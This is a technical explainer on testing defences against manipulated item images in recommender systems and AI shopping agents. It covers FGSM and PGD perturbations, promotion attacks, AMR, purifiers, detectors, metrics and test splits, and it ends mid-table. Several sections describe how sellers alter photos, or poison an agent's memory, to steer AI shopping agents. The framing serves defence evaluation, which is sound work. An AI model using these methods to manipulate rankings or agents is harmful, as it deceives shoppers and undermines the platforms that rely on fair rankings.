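# Testing defences against manipulated item images in recommender systems: attack methods, budgets, iterations and unseen attacks

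## How altered item images mislead a recommender, and the kinds of defence

A recommender system ranks the items of a catalogue for each user, mostly from records of what people have bought, clicked or rated. Many systems also use item pictures when looks matter to the buyer, as with clothes, food or houses. A *visually-aware recommender* is one whose scores depend partly on features computed from item images, so whoever controls a picture has some control over the ranking. An *item-image attack* is a deliberate change to an item's picture, meant to alter how a recommender or shopping agent ranks or chooses items. The change can be too faint for a shopper to notice. Engineers can defend against such attacks in several ways. Testing a defence means choosing attacks to run against it, but a real attacker may choose different ones.

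### Who supplies the pictures

A catalogue can contain millions of items, too many for most platforms to photograph, so platforms ask the items' providers for pictures. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of Amazon, where sellers upload product photos, and YouTube, where creators upload thumbnails. These providers earn more when their items rank higher in users' recommendations. Most older attacks on recommenders rely on fake accounts that leave fake ratings, whereas a seller can alter a photo that the platform already asks for.

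Platforms rescale and recompress uploaded images, which can weaken an attack by removing its carefully computed noise. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on short-video covers. A pixel attack computed with full knowledge of the model put a video into the top 500 for 91.5% of the targeted users, but for only 0.6% after simulated transcoding, cropping and JPEG compression. Cruder edits survived much better. Captions burned into the cover, stickers, recolouring and extra hashtags, chosen by repeatedly querying the ranking model, still raised a new video by 32.0 percentile points. Which attacks threaten a platform therefore depends partly on how it processes uploaded images.

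### From picture to score

The standard example of a visually aware recommender is VBPR (Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking; He and McAuley, 2015), which turns a picture into a score in three steps.

First, a neural network called the *feature extractor* turns the item image into the list of numbers the recommender uses. The extractor is usually a network that somebody else trained to classify photographs, with its last layer removed. He and McAuley used one trained on 1.2 million labelled images and took 4,096 numbers from it per picture. Second, a matrix maps this list to a much shorter one, of perhaps 20 numbers, which the recommender can compare with a user's tastes. Third, the recommender combines the result with information about the item from past purchases and computes a score.

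The original formula has separate visual tastes for each user and several bias terms. Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, merged the two sets of user tastes into one, saw no significant difference in their experiments, and arrived at a shorter version that later work on defences took over:

r = γ_u · (γ_i + E f_i)

- r is the score of item i for user u. The recommender sorts items by it.
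- γ_u is the user's vector of latent factors, a short list of numbers that stands for the user's tastes.
- γ_i is the item's vector of latent factors, learned from who bought or clicked it.
- f_i is the feature vector that the extractor computes from the item's picture.
- E is the matrix that maps f_i into the same space as γ_i. All items share it.
- The dot means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products.

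Training adjusts γ_u, γ_i and E but keeps the extractor fixed. It uses triples of a user u, an item i that the user chose and an item j that the user did not, and it lowers the *BPR loss*, which is the sum of −ln σ(r_ui − r_uj) over the triples plus a penalty on large parameters. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when chosen items score well above the others.

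An example with two factors and two features shows that a small change can reverse a ranking. Let γ_u = (1, 2), and let E have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 2).

| Item | γ_i | f_i | E f_i | γ_i + E f_i | Score r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.40, 0.30) | (0.50, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.70, 0.70) | 2.10 |
| B | (0.25, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.20) | (0.75, 0.60) | 1.95 |
| B, altered picture | (0.25, 0.40) | (0.65, 0.15) | (0.50, 0.30) | (0.75, 0.70) | 2.15 |

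Item B overtakes item A when B's seller finds a picture that changes each of B's features by 0.05. The direction of the change matters as much as its size. For this user, one unit of the first feature is worth 1 point of score and one unit of the second is worth 3 (these are the entries of γ_u multiplied by E). If the second feature had gone down by 0.05 instead of up, B's score would have fallen to 1.85.

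Altering an image affects the scores of new items most. Nobody has bought these items yet, so γ_i holds no information. Tang and colleagues set γ_i to zero for such items, so the score depends entirely on the image. In their test sets, 52.6% of the Pinterest items and 45.9% of the Amazon items had not occurred in training.

A seller can change only the pixels of an image, from which the extractor computes the features f_i. Tang and colleagues name two ways a tiny change in pixels can cause a large change in the score. The extractor may amplify it into a large change in f_i, or f_i may change only slightly but the score may be oversensitive to that change. Both can happen in the same system, and a defence may fix one but not the other.

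### FGSM and PGD

An attacker finds the right direction by computing a gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast a target quantity L would rise if that value increased slightly. An attacker with full access to the model can use the same backward calculation that engineers use to train networks. Partial access can also be enough. Cohen and colleagues split the gradient into the effect of pixels on features and the effect of features on the score. Calculating the effect of pixels on features requires only the extractor, which is often a public network. They estimated the effect of features on the score by submitting slightly different pictures and observing how the scores changed.

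The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, makes one move:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the clean image, x* the attacked one and ∇L the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel value, +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full ε. This *perturbation budget* is the largest change the attacker may make, usually to any single pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

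Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why such small changes add up. If a model responds roughly linearly to n inputs with weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction that raises the output will raise it by about ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the budget per pixel stays fixed, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

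FGSM trusts the gradient at the clean image for the whole length of the step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as a method built for speed, with no claim to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh before each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a step is

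x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L at x_t) )

where α is the step size, t counts the *iterations* (the steps in which an attack improves its perturbation), and Π is the projection, which pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from its clean value back to the edge of the allowed range. Their standard setting for small colour photographs was ε = 8 and α = 2, with 7 iterations in training and 20 in the hardest test. They start from a random point within the budget; the example below starts from the clean image to keep the arithmetic plain.

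Suppose a pixel has a value of 120, so the budget of 8 allows any value from 112 to 128. In the first column of results, L keeps rising as the pixel gets brighter. In the second, L rises until the pixel reaches 125 and then falls, for example as L = −(x − 125)², where x is the pixel value.

| Step | L keeps rising | L peaks at 125 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean value | 120 | 120 |
| FGSM, one step of 8 | 128 | 128 |
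| PGD, iteration 1 | 122 | 122 |
| PGD, iteration 2 | 124 | 124 |
| PGD, iteration 3 | 126 | 126 |
| PGD, iteration 4 | 128 | 124 |
| PGD, iteration 5 | 130, pulled back to 128 | 126 |
| PGD, iteration 6 | 130, pulled back to 128 | 124 |
| PGD, iteration 7 | 130, pulled back to 128 | 126 |

For the first pixel, both methods end in the same place, but PGD takes seven times as much work. For the second, FGSM overshoots the peak and reaches L = −9, while PGD ends next to the peak at L = −1. In a real image, the gradient at one pixel also changes direction because thousands of other pixels have changed, so cases like the second are common.

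The budget limits how far the pixel may end up from its original value, while the step size and number of iterations determine how well the attacker uses that budget. With α = 2 and only three iterations, the first pixel would have stopped at 126 and left a quarter of the budget unused, so a "PGD attack with ε = 8" can be considerably weaker than it sounds. A step size that is too large brings back FGSM's overshooting. In results from Mądry and colleagues, the same defended network's accuracy fell from 56.1% against FGSM to 50.0% against 7 iterations of PGD and 45.8% against 20, all at ε = 8.

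Some iterative attacks leave out the projection, so more iterations change the image more. Cohen and colleagues add a small fixed amount in the favourable direction at every step (they call this step size ε, which can cause confusion) and limit the total change by limiting the number of steps. The image's similarity to the original, measured by SSIM (1 means identical), fell from 0.965 after 10 steps to 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30. They stopped at 20 steps because beyond that, noise began to show on the plain white backgrounds that most product photos have.

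### Spoiling the list or promoting one item

FGSM and PGD are methods for raising L, and the attacker can choose what L measures. An *untargeted attack* tries only to make the recommendations worse. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the BPR loss itself as L, so the perturbation lowers the scores of items a user likes and raises the scores of items the user does not. In the example above, this attack would alter both pictures. If A's features each fell by 0.05 and B's each rose by 0.05, A's score would drop to 1.90 and B's would rise to 2.15.

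This attack requires control of other sellers' pictures, and it is hard to see which seller would profit. It makes more sense as a stress test, or as sabotage by someone with access to the image store.

A *promotion attack* tries to raise one chosen item in many users' lists. Here L is the score of that item, and the attacker needs only the item's own picture. Raising the item for many users is hard because the same change can affect their scores differently. For a second user with γ_u = (2, −0.5), a unit of the first feature adds 2 points and a unit of the second subtracts 3. The altered picture that raised B's score by 0.20 for the first user lowers it by 0.05 for this one. The attacker therefore has to pick a group of users and search for a change that raises the item's score across the group. The attack's success can differ between the two users, so a defence can work well for one and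 badly for the other.

Adding pixel noise is only one way to alter an image. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), an attack that combines altered images with user interactions, cites earlier attacks that alter an image's style or use images from a guided diffusion model.

### Three kinds of defence

A defender can step in at three points between the upload and the score.

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. It changes the parameters of the recommender or the extractor and adds nothing to the pipeline at run time. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, an inner step finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that perturbed input. The inner step has to use a real attack rather than random noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mix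 of clean and FGSM images, its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another.

A *purifier* is a defence that cleans every image before the recommender or agent sees it. It sits in front of the extractor and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, so it is easy to add to a running shop. Some purifiers need no attacked images. A diffusion purifier, for example, adds random noise to the image and then uses a generative model to remove it. Others are denoisers, networks trained on pairs of clean and attacked images, like the one that Yin and colleagues built. Because a purifier processes every image, it also alters unattacked ones, and the performance lost on those is its *clean cost*.

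A *detector* labels images as clean or attacked. It runs at the same point as a purifier, or earlier, when the image is uploaded, but it does not repair anything. Someone still has to decide whether to reject a flagged image, send it to a human or rank the item without it. The harm to clean images also differs, because a detector can mistakenly flag honest sellers' photos.

Purifiers and detectors work on pixels, before the extractor can amplify a perturbation. Adversarial training can act at either of the two weak points that Tang and colleagues identified, depending on what it perturbs.

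### AMR, the early defence

Tang and colleagues proposed Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), the early adversarial-training defence for this setting, in 2018. AMR scores items with the short formula above, so *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020) treats AMR and VBPR as the same predictor with different training.

The obvious plan would have been to perturb pixels during training. Tang and colleagues decided against it for two reasons. The extractor would then have to learn along with the recommender, and purchase data is too sparse to train so large a network without overfitting. Every training step would also have to send gradients back through the whole extractor, which is slow. So AMR perturbs the features directly and replaces f_i with f_i + Δ_i. Training starts from a finished VBPR model and repeats two moves for each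 triple of user, chosen item and other item:

1. Find the Δ for both items that raises the BPR loss most, with the length of each Δ at most ε. AMR takes one step along the gradient, scaled to length exactly ε. (Tang and colleagues also tried the sign version from FGSM and found it less effective here.)
2. Adjust γ_u, γ_i, γ_j and E to lower the ordinary loss plus λ times the loss under that perturbation.

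λ sets how much the attacked case counts; when λ is zero, AMR is the same as VBPR. Because the score is linear in the features, the worst change of length ε shifts an item's score by exactly ε times the length of the vector γ_u E. In the example, that vector is (1, 3), with length 3.16. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can lower A's score by 0.32 and raise B's by 0.32, which turns A's lead of 0.15 into a deficit of about 0.48. Training therefore favours widening the lead or shortening the vector, which makes the score less sensitive to the features.

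This worked in Tang and colleagues' test. They measured NDCG@10, which is higher when the right item is nearer the top of a list of ten. On Amazon data, perturbations of ε = 0.1 reduced VBPR's NDCG@10 by 30.4% and AMR's by 5.3%; at ε = 0.2 the losses were 67.7% and 20.2%. The gap was smaller on Pinterest, with losses of 31.8% and 18.4% at ε = 0.2. AMR also ranked items better than VBPR on clean data.

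Two things limit the conclusions these numbers support. First, ε is a distance in feature space, not a budget in pixel values. Second, Tang and colleagues describe the test as perturbing the images, but the perturbation they refer back to seems to be the feature-level one from training. AMR doesn't change the extractor, so if a seller finds a pixel change that moves f_i further than ε, the training did not cover it. The linear score does give AMR some breadth, because it makes no difference which attack moved the features if they moved by less than ε, but how far real attacks move them has to be measured.

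### Shopping agents

Altered product photos can also mislead AI shopping agents, which choose what to buy from a screenshot of a shop page, photos included, rather than from VBPR scores. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, study a seller who alters a single product photo by at most 8/255 per pixel value to make an agent choose that product. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) likewise assumes a merchant who can change only their own picture. The attacker may not need access to the agent's model. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary PGD on public image models and found that the resulting images also misled commercial assistants. Defences used for recommenders can also be applied to agents. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, put diffusion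 purifiers in front of an agent.

### What success against known attacks leaves open

Training a network on one attack sometimes protects it against others. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against PGD also resisted various other gradient-based attacks, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. In the same experiments, networks trained on FGSM with a large budget learned the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and were not robust to PGD. The two attacks had the same budget and goal, and differed only in how they searched.

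In a more recent case, Wang and colleagues trained AMR on feature perturbations in their short-video recommender, then attacked it with the captions, stickers and hashtags described earlier, none of which had been used in training. AMR reduced the gain from these edits from 29.2 percentile points to 2.4, but it also lowered NDCG@10 by 36%, whereas Tang and colleagues had seen an improvement in their system. Edits with other keywords and fonts still gained 18.9 points against AMR, compared with 17.9 against the undefended model. An evaluation limited to the first set of edits could have reported protection against unseen edits, but stopping the attacks used in training, or even a few others, does not show that a defence will stop the rest.

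## Stating the attacker's aim and choosing what to measure

AMR can pass one test and fail another because the two tests represent different attackers. An evaluator should therefore write down who the attacker is before running any attack, then choose measures that fit the attacker's aim. A measure suited to one aim can completely miss an attack with a different aim.

### The threat model

A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, who study sellers promoting new products, define theirs by intent, knowledge and scale (how many items the attacker alters at once). For item-image attacks in general, an evaluator should be able to answer four questions:

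1. What does the attacker want? If the aim is promotion, for which users, and how high must the item land?
2. What does the attacker know about the recommender, the feature extractor, the user data and the defence? Can the attacker also submit trial pictures and see the scores?
3. Which images may the attacker change, and when?
4. Does the change enter at the pixels or directly in the feature vector?

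"Promoting an item" is a vague description of the attacker's aim. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) separates attacks on the ranking from attacks that make a classifier assign the item to a different category. A new category does not directly change the item's rank, and success against a classifier is a poor predictor of harm to rankings, so the evaluator should measure the effect on the ranking in both cases.

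Liu and Larson describe three attackers with different levels of knowledge. The strongest is an insider who has the trained recommender's user vectors. They don't consider this very realistic, but it gives an upper bound on the damage. The middle attacker has the feature extractor and a picture of a product that sells well, and moves the new item's features closer to that product's. The weakest knows only which products sell well. User data also helps an attacker. When Cohen and colleagues let the attacker target users who shared one known item in their histories, the promoted item's hit rate was higher than in an attack on the general population.

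The threat model should state separately what the attacker knows about the defence. With adversarial training, an attacker who knows the recommender's parameters also knows the defence, because the defence consists of those parameters. A purifier is a separate network, so an attacker can know everything about the recommender without knowing the purifier. Yin and colleagues give their attacker the purchase data, the images, the recommender and the extractor, but do not list the denoiser.

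On the third question, Liu and Larson let the attacker alter one item at a time, since a small attack is the least likely to be noticed. They also note that a platform could forbid sellers from changing an item's photo once the item has started to sell. This would leave only new items open to attack, but any item could still be attacked before its first sales.

Published evaluations differ on nearly every point. The table includes *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026), which presents a defence for recommenders that use both images and text.

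| | Yin and colleagues, main test | Liu and Larson, middle attacker | Xian and colleagues | Seip and Hein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Spoil the rankings | Promote a new item | Promote an unpopular item | Make an agent choose a product |
| Knowledge | Purchase data, images, recommender, extractor | Extractor, picture of a popular item | Whole recommender | Agent's model or the open model behind it, page layout |
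| Images changed | All | One | One | One |
| Entry point | Pixels | Pixels | Image and text features | Pixels |

### Why robustness to feature changes is a different claim

Suppose a defence holds against every change to the feature vector of length ρ or less. Whether it also holds against pixel changes within a budget ε depends on the extractor F:

D(ε) = the largest value of ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ over all pixel changes δ within the budget

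The feature-level result covers the pixel attack only if D(ε) ≤ ρ. Nobody can determine D(ε) by inspecting a deep network, and running attacks gives only a lower bound on it. Failing to find an image that moves the features by more than ρ therefore doesn't prove that D(ε) ≤ ρ.

Conversely, a defence that fails a feature-level test may still be good enough against sellers. Such a test edits the feature vector and bypasses a purifier, so even a perfect purifier would not improve the result. It can also produce vectors that no picture would yield.

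AMR had held up well under small feature perturbations, but it did not help when Yin and colleagues attacked the pixels. On their Amazon Men data, the share of users whose held-out item reached the top ten fell from 0.427 to 0.026 under FGSM with AMR, and from 0.426 to 0.029 without it. Under PGD, it fell to zero with or without AMR. This was a harsh test, since the attacker altered the pictures of both wanted and unwanted items and AMR had only five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. But Liu and Larson, who altered one new item at a time, also found AMR insufficient.

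The defence in *Band Together*, UAT-MC, trains the recommender on coordinated changes to image and text features. Xian and colleagues also test it on feature changes, because these allow finer and more efficient manipulation. Their results therefore support a claim about changes to features. When Wang and colleagues tested UAT-MC against added captions, stickers and hashtags, they could not raise its training budget above 0.1 without ruining the recommendations, and these edits moved the features far beyond that budget. UAT-MC still reduced the gain from the edits from 29.2 percentile points to 16.5.

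### Hit ratio and NDCG, for untargeted attacks

An untargeted attacker wants to make recommendations worse, so the evaluation should measure recommendation quality. The usual procedure is to hide one item that each user chose, train the recommender on the rest, and check where it ranks the hidden item. Let rank_u be the hidden item's position for user u, and |U| the number of users.

HR@N = (number of users with rank_u ≤ N) / |U|

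NDCG@N = (1/|U|) · Σ 1/log₂(rank_u + 1), summed over users with rank_u ≤ N

The hit ratio (HR) depends only on whether the hidden item is in the list, while NDCG also depends on its position. If three users' hidden items rank 1st, 3rd and 12th, HR@10 is 2/3 and NDCG@10 is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.50. If an attack then pushes the first item down to 9th place, NDCG@10 falls to 0.27 but HR@10 stays at 2/3, so an evaluation that reports only HR would miss the change.

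The formulas can also be used to check published tables. Each hit adds between 1/log₂(N + 1) and 1 to the NDCG sum, so NDCG@N must lie between HR@N / log₂(N + 1) and HR@N. For the undefended recommender on clean Amazon Men images, Yin and colleagues report an HR@5 of 0.3122, which implies an NDCG@5 of at least 0.121, but their table lists 0.1123. The two numbers can't both be right under these formulas, so comparisons with that clean baseline need care. Their Amazon Fashion figures pass the check.

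Neither measure suits promotion. Suppose a seller gets one item to the top of every user's list. Every hidden item below it moves down one place, so HR@10 loses only the hits where the hidden item was 10th. With 1,000 users, 300 hits and 10 hidden items in 10th place, HR@10 falls only from 0.30 to 0.29, although the attack succeeded completely.

### Ranking against 100 items or against the whole catalogue

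Ranking a whole catalogue for every user is slow, so Yin and colleagues take a common shortcut: for each user, they rank the held-out item against 100 random items. The resulting HR and NDCG measure the item's position among these 101 items, so they aren't comparable with scores computed over the whole catalogue.

If the hidden item's true rank is r in a catalogue of n items, a sample of m items will contain, on average, m·(r − 1)/(n − 1) items that rank above it. Amazon Men has 110,636 items, so with a sample of about 100, an item in 5,000th place will have about 4.5 sampled items above it. It will count as a top-ten hit about 98% of the time, even though shoppers don't scroll far enough to see it.

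*Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) shows that this sampling shortcut can reverse a comparison between two recommenders. In an invented catalogue of 10,000 items, one recommender ranks the right item 100th in all five test cases. The other ranks it 2nd, 212th, 743rd, 1,548th and 5,342nd. The sampled values use 99 random items and are averaged over 1,000 repetitions.

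| | HR@10, full | HR@10, sampled | NDCG, full | NDCG, sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 100th | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.724 |
| Once 2nd, otherwise poor | 0.200 | 0.567 | 0.208 | 0.460 |

The same reversal can happen to two defences under attack. Sampling also makes moderate attacks hard to detect. On Amazon Men, an attack that moves the right item from 5th place to 5,000th would barely change the sampled HR@10. A collapse in the sampled measure is easier to trust. The sampled HR@10 of zero that Yin and colleagues report under PGD means that at least ten of the 100 random items outranked the right one for all or nearly all users.

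Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, advise against computing metrics on a sample of items and offer corrections for studies that cannot avoid it. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, are less sure. They compared the rankings of many recommenders under ordinary test designs with the rankings from much denser user feedback. On film data, when the target was a list of ten very interesting films, the best agreement was 0.29 (where 1 means the same order), from a popularity-weighted sample of 1,000 items, while the full catalogue gave 0.26. For a list of 100, the full catalogue did best, at 0.43. No design was best everywhere. Ordinary records leave out items that users never saw, and sampling may offset some of that bias.

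This is a good reason for caution when judging which recommender serves people best, but it matters less for attacks. An evaluator can tell from the system's output, without any record of the user's taste, whether an altered picture brought an item into that user's top 50. The evaluator should rank the full catalogue, at least for a subset of users if computing time is short.

### Prediction shift and hit rate, for promotion

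*Prediction shift* is the average change in the promoted item's score:

Δ_i = (1/|U|) · Σ_u (r′_ui − r_ui)

where r_ui is item i's score for user u before the attack and r′_ui its score afterwards. With several promoted items, the evaluator averages Δ_i over them. The measure is cheap and picks up small effects, so it is useful for finding out whether an attack works at all. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) objects that it does not measure an attack's power, and divides the change by the largest possible one. That works for star ratings, but VBPR scores have no fixed maximum. In Yin and colleagues' promotion tests, Liu and Larson's insider attack has a shift of 4.25 at ε = 16. Without the spread of the other items' scores, nobody can tell whether 4.25 points are enough to reach the top ten.

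The two-item example from the first section shows how misleading a prediction shift can be. B's score rose by 0.20 for the first user and fell by 0.05 for the second, an average shift of only 0.075. But B overtook A for the first user and stayed ahead for the second (1.15 against 1.05), so it went from first place in one list to first in both.

The *hit rate of the promoted item* measures what the seller is after. Xian and colleagues define it, with K = 50, as

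Hit_i@K = (number of users with item i in their top K) / |U|

and add a relative gain:

Gain = (Hit_after − Hit_before) / Hit_before

This hit rate, Hit_i@K, tracks the same promoted item for every user and rises when an attack succeeds. It is easy to confuse with HR@N, which tracks a different hidden item for each user and falls when an attack succeeds.

Relative gain becomes very large when the starting hit rate is near zero, and it is undefined at zero. The lamps below are hypothetical items in a shop with 100,000 users.

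| | Lists before | Lists after | Hit rate | Change in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown lamp | 10 | 510 | 0.01% → 0.51% | 0.5 | 5,000% |
| Well-known lamp | 5,000 | 15,000 | 5% → 15% | 10 | 200% |

The attack on the well-known lamp reached 20 times as many additional users, but its relative gain was one twenty-fifth as large. There is a similar mismatch in Xian and colleagues' results for undefended VBPR under FGSM. On sports products, the average hit rate rose from 0.025% to 6.547%, which they report as a gain of 25,723%. This means that an average product went from appearing in the lists of about 9 of 35,598 users to about 2,330. On baby products, the hit rate rose from 0.667% to 3.865%, a gain of 479%. The relative gain for sports products is 54 times that for baby products, but the increase in percentage points is only about twice as large. An evaluator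 should report the hit rates before and after the attack, and treat the relative gain as an extra.

Wang and colleagues use two other measures. *Rank-percentile gain* is how far the item climbs on average, in percentage points of the catalogue, and *reach* is the share of targeted users who have it in their top 500. The two measures can make the same defence look quite different. UAT-MC reduced the percentile gain from 29.2 points to 16.5, a cut of 43%. Without a defence, the edits raised reach from 1.6% to 12.8%. With UAT-MC, they raised it from 1.1% to 3.4%, a 79% smaller increase. Most of the remaining climb was too far down the list for users to notice.

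Wang and colleagues also ran a control that other promotion tests could copy. They repeated the full search for good edits with random words in place of captions and hashtags chosen to suit the target audience. Random words achieved 25.7 of the attack's 32.0 points. The model evidently ranked videos higher for almost any well-placed visible edit. A defence that only checked whether captions suit the video would therefore have missed most of the problem.

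### Attack success, for shopping agents

An agent chooses a product instead of ranking a list, so the measure is a simple share:

attack success rate = (trials in which the agent chooses the attacker's product) / (all trials)

The rate at which an agent picks a product with an altered picture means little without the rate for the unaltered picture. Seip and Hein show the agent five products, so it would pick the attacker's product about 20% of the time without an attack. With their attack, the rate reached 83.7% on average. In one of their set-ups, a rival attack called TRAP scored 12.6%, compared with 19.5% for the clean picture, so the attack made the product less likely to be picked.

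*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* has a different baseline. Each of its 200 scenarios offers one expensive and one cheap item, and an attack succeeds when the agent picks the expensive one. Chance would give 50%, but one of the agents, which attends to price, chose the expensive item in only 4% of cases when unattacked. Random noise raised this to 7%, and the full attack raised it to 82%. A success rate of 20% would therefore be a serious effect here, although it would match the baseline in Seip and Hein's shop.

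The definition of success becomes harder when the agent answers in words. Qian (2026), in *Visual Inception*, studies agents that store pictures from users in a long-term memory and consult them when planning later purchases. The attacker alters an uploaded picture, such as a photo of a living room, so that it later steers the agent towards certain products. Qian's broad measure is the *goal-hit rate*:

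GHR = share of trials in which cos(E(R), E(G)) > 0.75

R is the agent's recommendation, G is the attacker's goal, E turns text into a vector, and the cosine is near 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. This measure counts every recommendation that resembles the goal, including those the agent would have made anyway. The stricter *memory-attributed rate* counts only those that can be traced to the altered image by further checks.

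Against an undefended agent, the goal-hit rate was 85.1% and the memory-attributed rate was 82.3%. Human judges, who decided whether the recommendations in 500 cases seemed natural or suspiciously promoted, put the attack's success at 78.1%. Moving the similarity threshold between 0.70 and 0.80 had a larger effect, shifting the goal-hit rate by about 8 points either way, though the order of the methods mostly stayed the same. Claims that one defence beats another may therefore be more reliable than claims about exact success rates.

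One of the checks behind the stricter rate is questionable. Qian removes the target products from the catalogue and runs the agent again. If it still recommends something from the same brand or category, Qian attributes the original hit to the altered picture. But a user who asked for a desk chair should get a desk chair with or without an attack. Qian's formal definition of influence avoids this problem by comparing the agent's hits when the altered picture is in memory with its hits after only that picture is deleted. This subtracts the hits that would have happened anyway, as the clean baseline does in a shopping test.

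### True and false positive rates, for detectors

A detector needs two numbers:

true positive rate (TPR) = attacked images flagged / all attacked images

false positive rate (FPR) = clean images flagged / all clean images

Many evaluations report accuracy, the share of all images that the detector labels correctly. Accuracy depends on the mix of attacked and clean images in the test. Yin and colleagues tested their detector on about equal numbers of each, but a shop will usually have far more clean images.

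Take a detector that is right on 97% of each class, so that TPR is 97% and FPR is 3%. In a test with equal numbers, 97% of its alarms are correct. Now assume a catalogue of a million images in which 1 in 1,000 is attacked:

| | Images | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked | 1,000 | 970 |
| Clean | 999,000 | 29,970 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 30,940 |

Only 970 of 30,940 alarms are correct, or about 3%. The share of correct alarms is called *precision*. If π is the share of attacked images, then

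precision = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π))

For half the alarms to be correct at the same TPR, the detector would have to flag only about 1 clean image in 1,000 instead of the current 30. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this problem, because a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate in this catalogue.

Whether 3% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged image. If the shop ranks the item without its picture for a day, nearly 30,000 honest sellers suffer a small loss. If staff have to check every flagged image, they will check about 31 clean pictures for each attacked one. An evaluator should therefore report TPR and FPR separately and calculate precision for several plausible values of π, since its true value is rarely known.

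### Clean cost, for every defence

Clean cost compares the same system on the same unattacked images, with and without the defence:

clean cost = M(defence off) − M(defence on)

M measures normal performance, such as HR or NDCG for a recommender, or the share of shopping tasks done correctly for an agent. For a detector, M is the FPR. Evaluators often report the change in M as a percentage of M(defence off), so they should print M with the defence off and on. Xian and colleagues' defence lowered VBPR's Recall@10 from 0.0586 to 0.0508 on sports products, a loss of 13%, and the loss on baby products was 5%. Recall@10 is the same as HR@10 when each user has one hidden item.

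The choice of clean images matters too. Honest sellers also add text, crop photos and correct colours, and a test set of untouched catalogue pictures contains few such edits made after training. Wang and colleagues tried a version of adversarial training that penalised the model whenever an edit raised a video's score. It did well on the attack measure, because attackers who used new keywords and fonts lost 22.7 percentile points. But the model had learned to lower the score of any edited cover. When an honest creator repeated the video's own title on its cover, the video dropped by 39.6 points, compared with 10.3 in the undefended system.

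## Dividing attacks among the training, validation and test sets

Even on a well-chosen measure, a defence scores too well when the test repeats the attacks from training. In machine learning, researchers normally fit a model on a training set, choose its settings on a validation set, and score it on a test set used for neither. An evaluator of a defence has to split the attacks this way as well as the images.

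### Why new images are not enough

Merra, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Denoise to Protect*, trained a purifier called AiD (Adversarial Image Denoiser) to protect VBPR. They altered the pictures of 200 random items with two promotion attacks: Liu and Larson's insider attack, and a full-access attack from Cohen and colleagues that follows the sign of the gradient. They ran the attacks for 1, 4 or 8 iterations and drew the budget at random between 1 and 16. They then put 160 of the items in the training set, 20 in the validation set and 20 in the test set.

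All three sets therefore use the same two attacks and the same range of strengths, but different items. On Amazon Men, with ε = 4 and one iteration, AiD reduced the average prediction shift from 2.22 to 0.56 for the insider attack and from 2.24 to 1.00 for the sign attack. This is good evidence that AiD removes the noise of these two attacks from new images, but little evidence of how well it would handle a third, because a denoiser can learn the particular noise that its training attacks add.

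Splitting by user shows even less, because different users buy the same products and the same picture can therefore appear in both training and test. The split also ignores which attacks are used. *A Robust Recommender System Against Adversarial and Shilling Attacks Using Diffusion Networks* (2025) split its data this way for UAPD, its diffusion purifier, using each user's last purchase for testing, the second-to-last for validation and the earlier ones for training.

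A claim about new attacks generalises over attacks, so the relevant sample size is the number of different attacks in the test. Ten thousand images from one *held-out attack* (an attack used neither to train the defence nor to choose its settings) give a precise estimate of the defence's performance against that attack, but they include only one example of a new attack.

### How a test attack can be new

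A test attack can differ from the training attacks in its method, budget, number of iterations or objective, in the model the attacker used to compute it, or in the items it alters. The table has two rows for new methods because a new method may only search better, or it may change the image in a new way.

| New in the test | Example | Claim that a good result supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | The training attack on other products' pictures | Same attack, new images |
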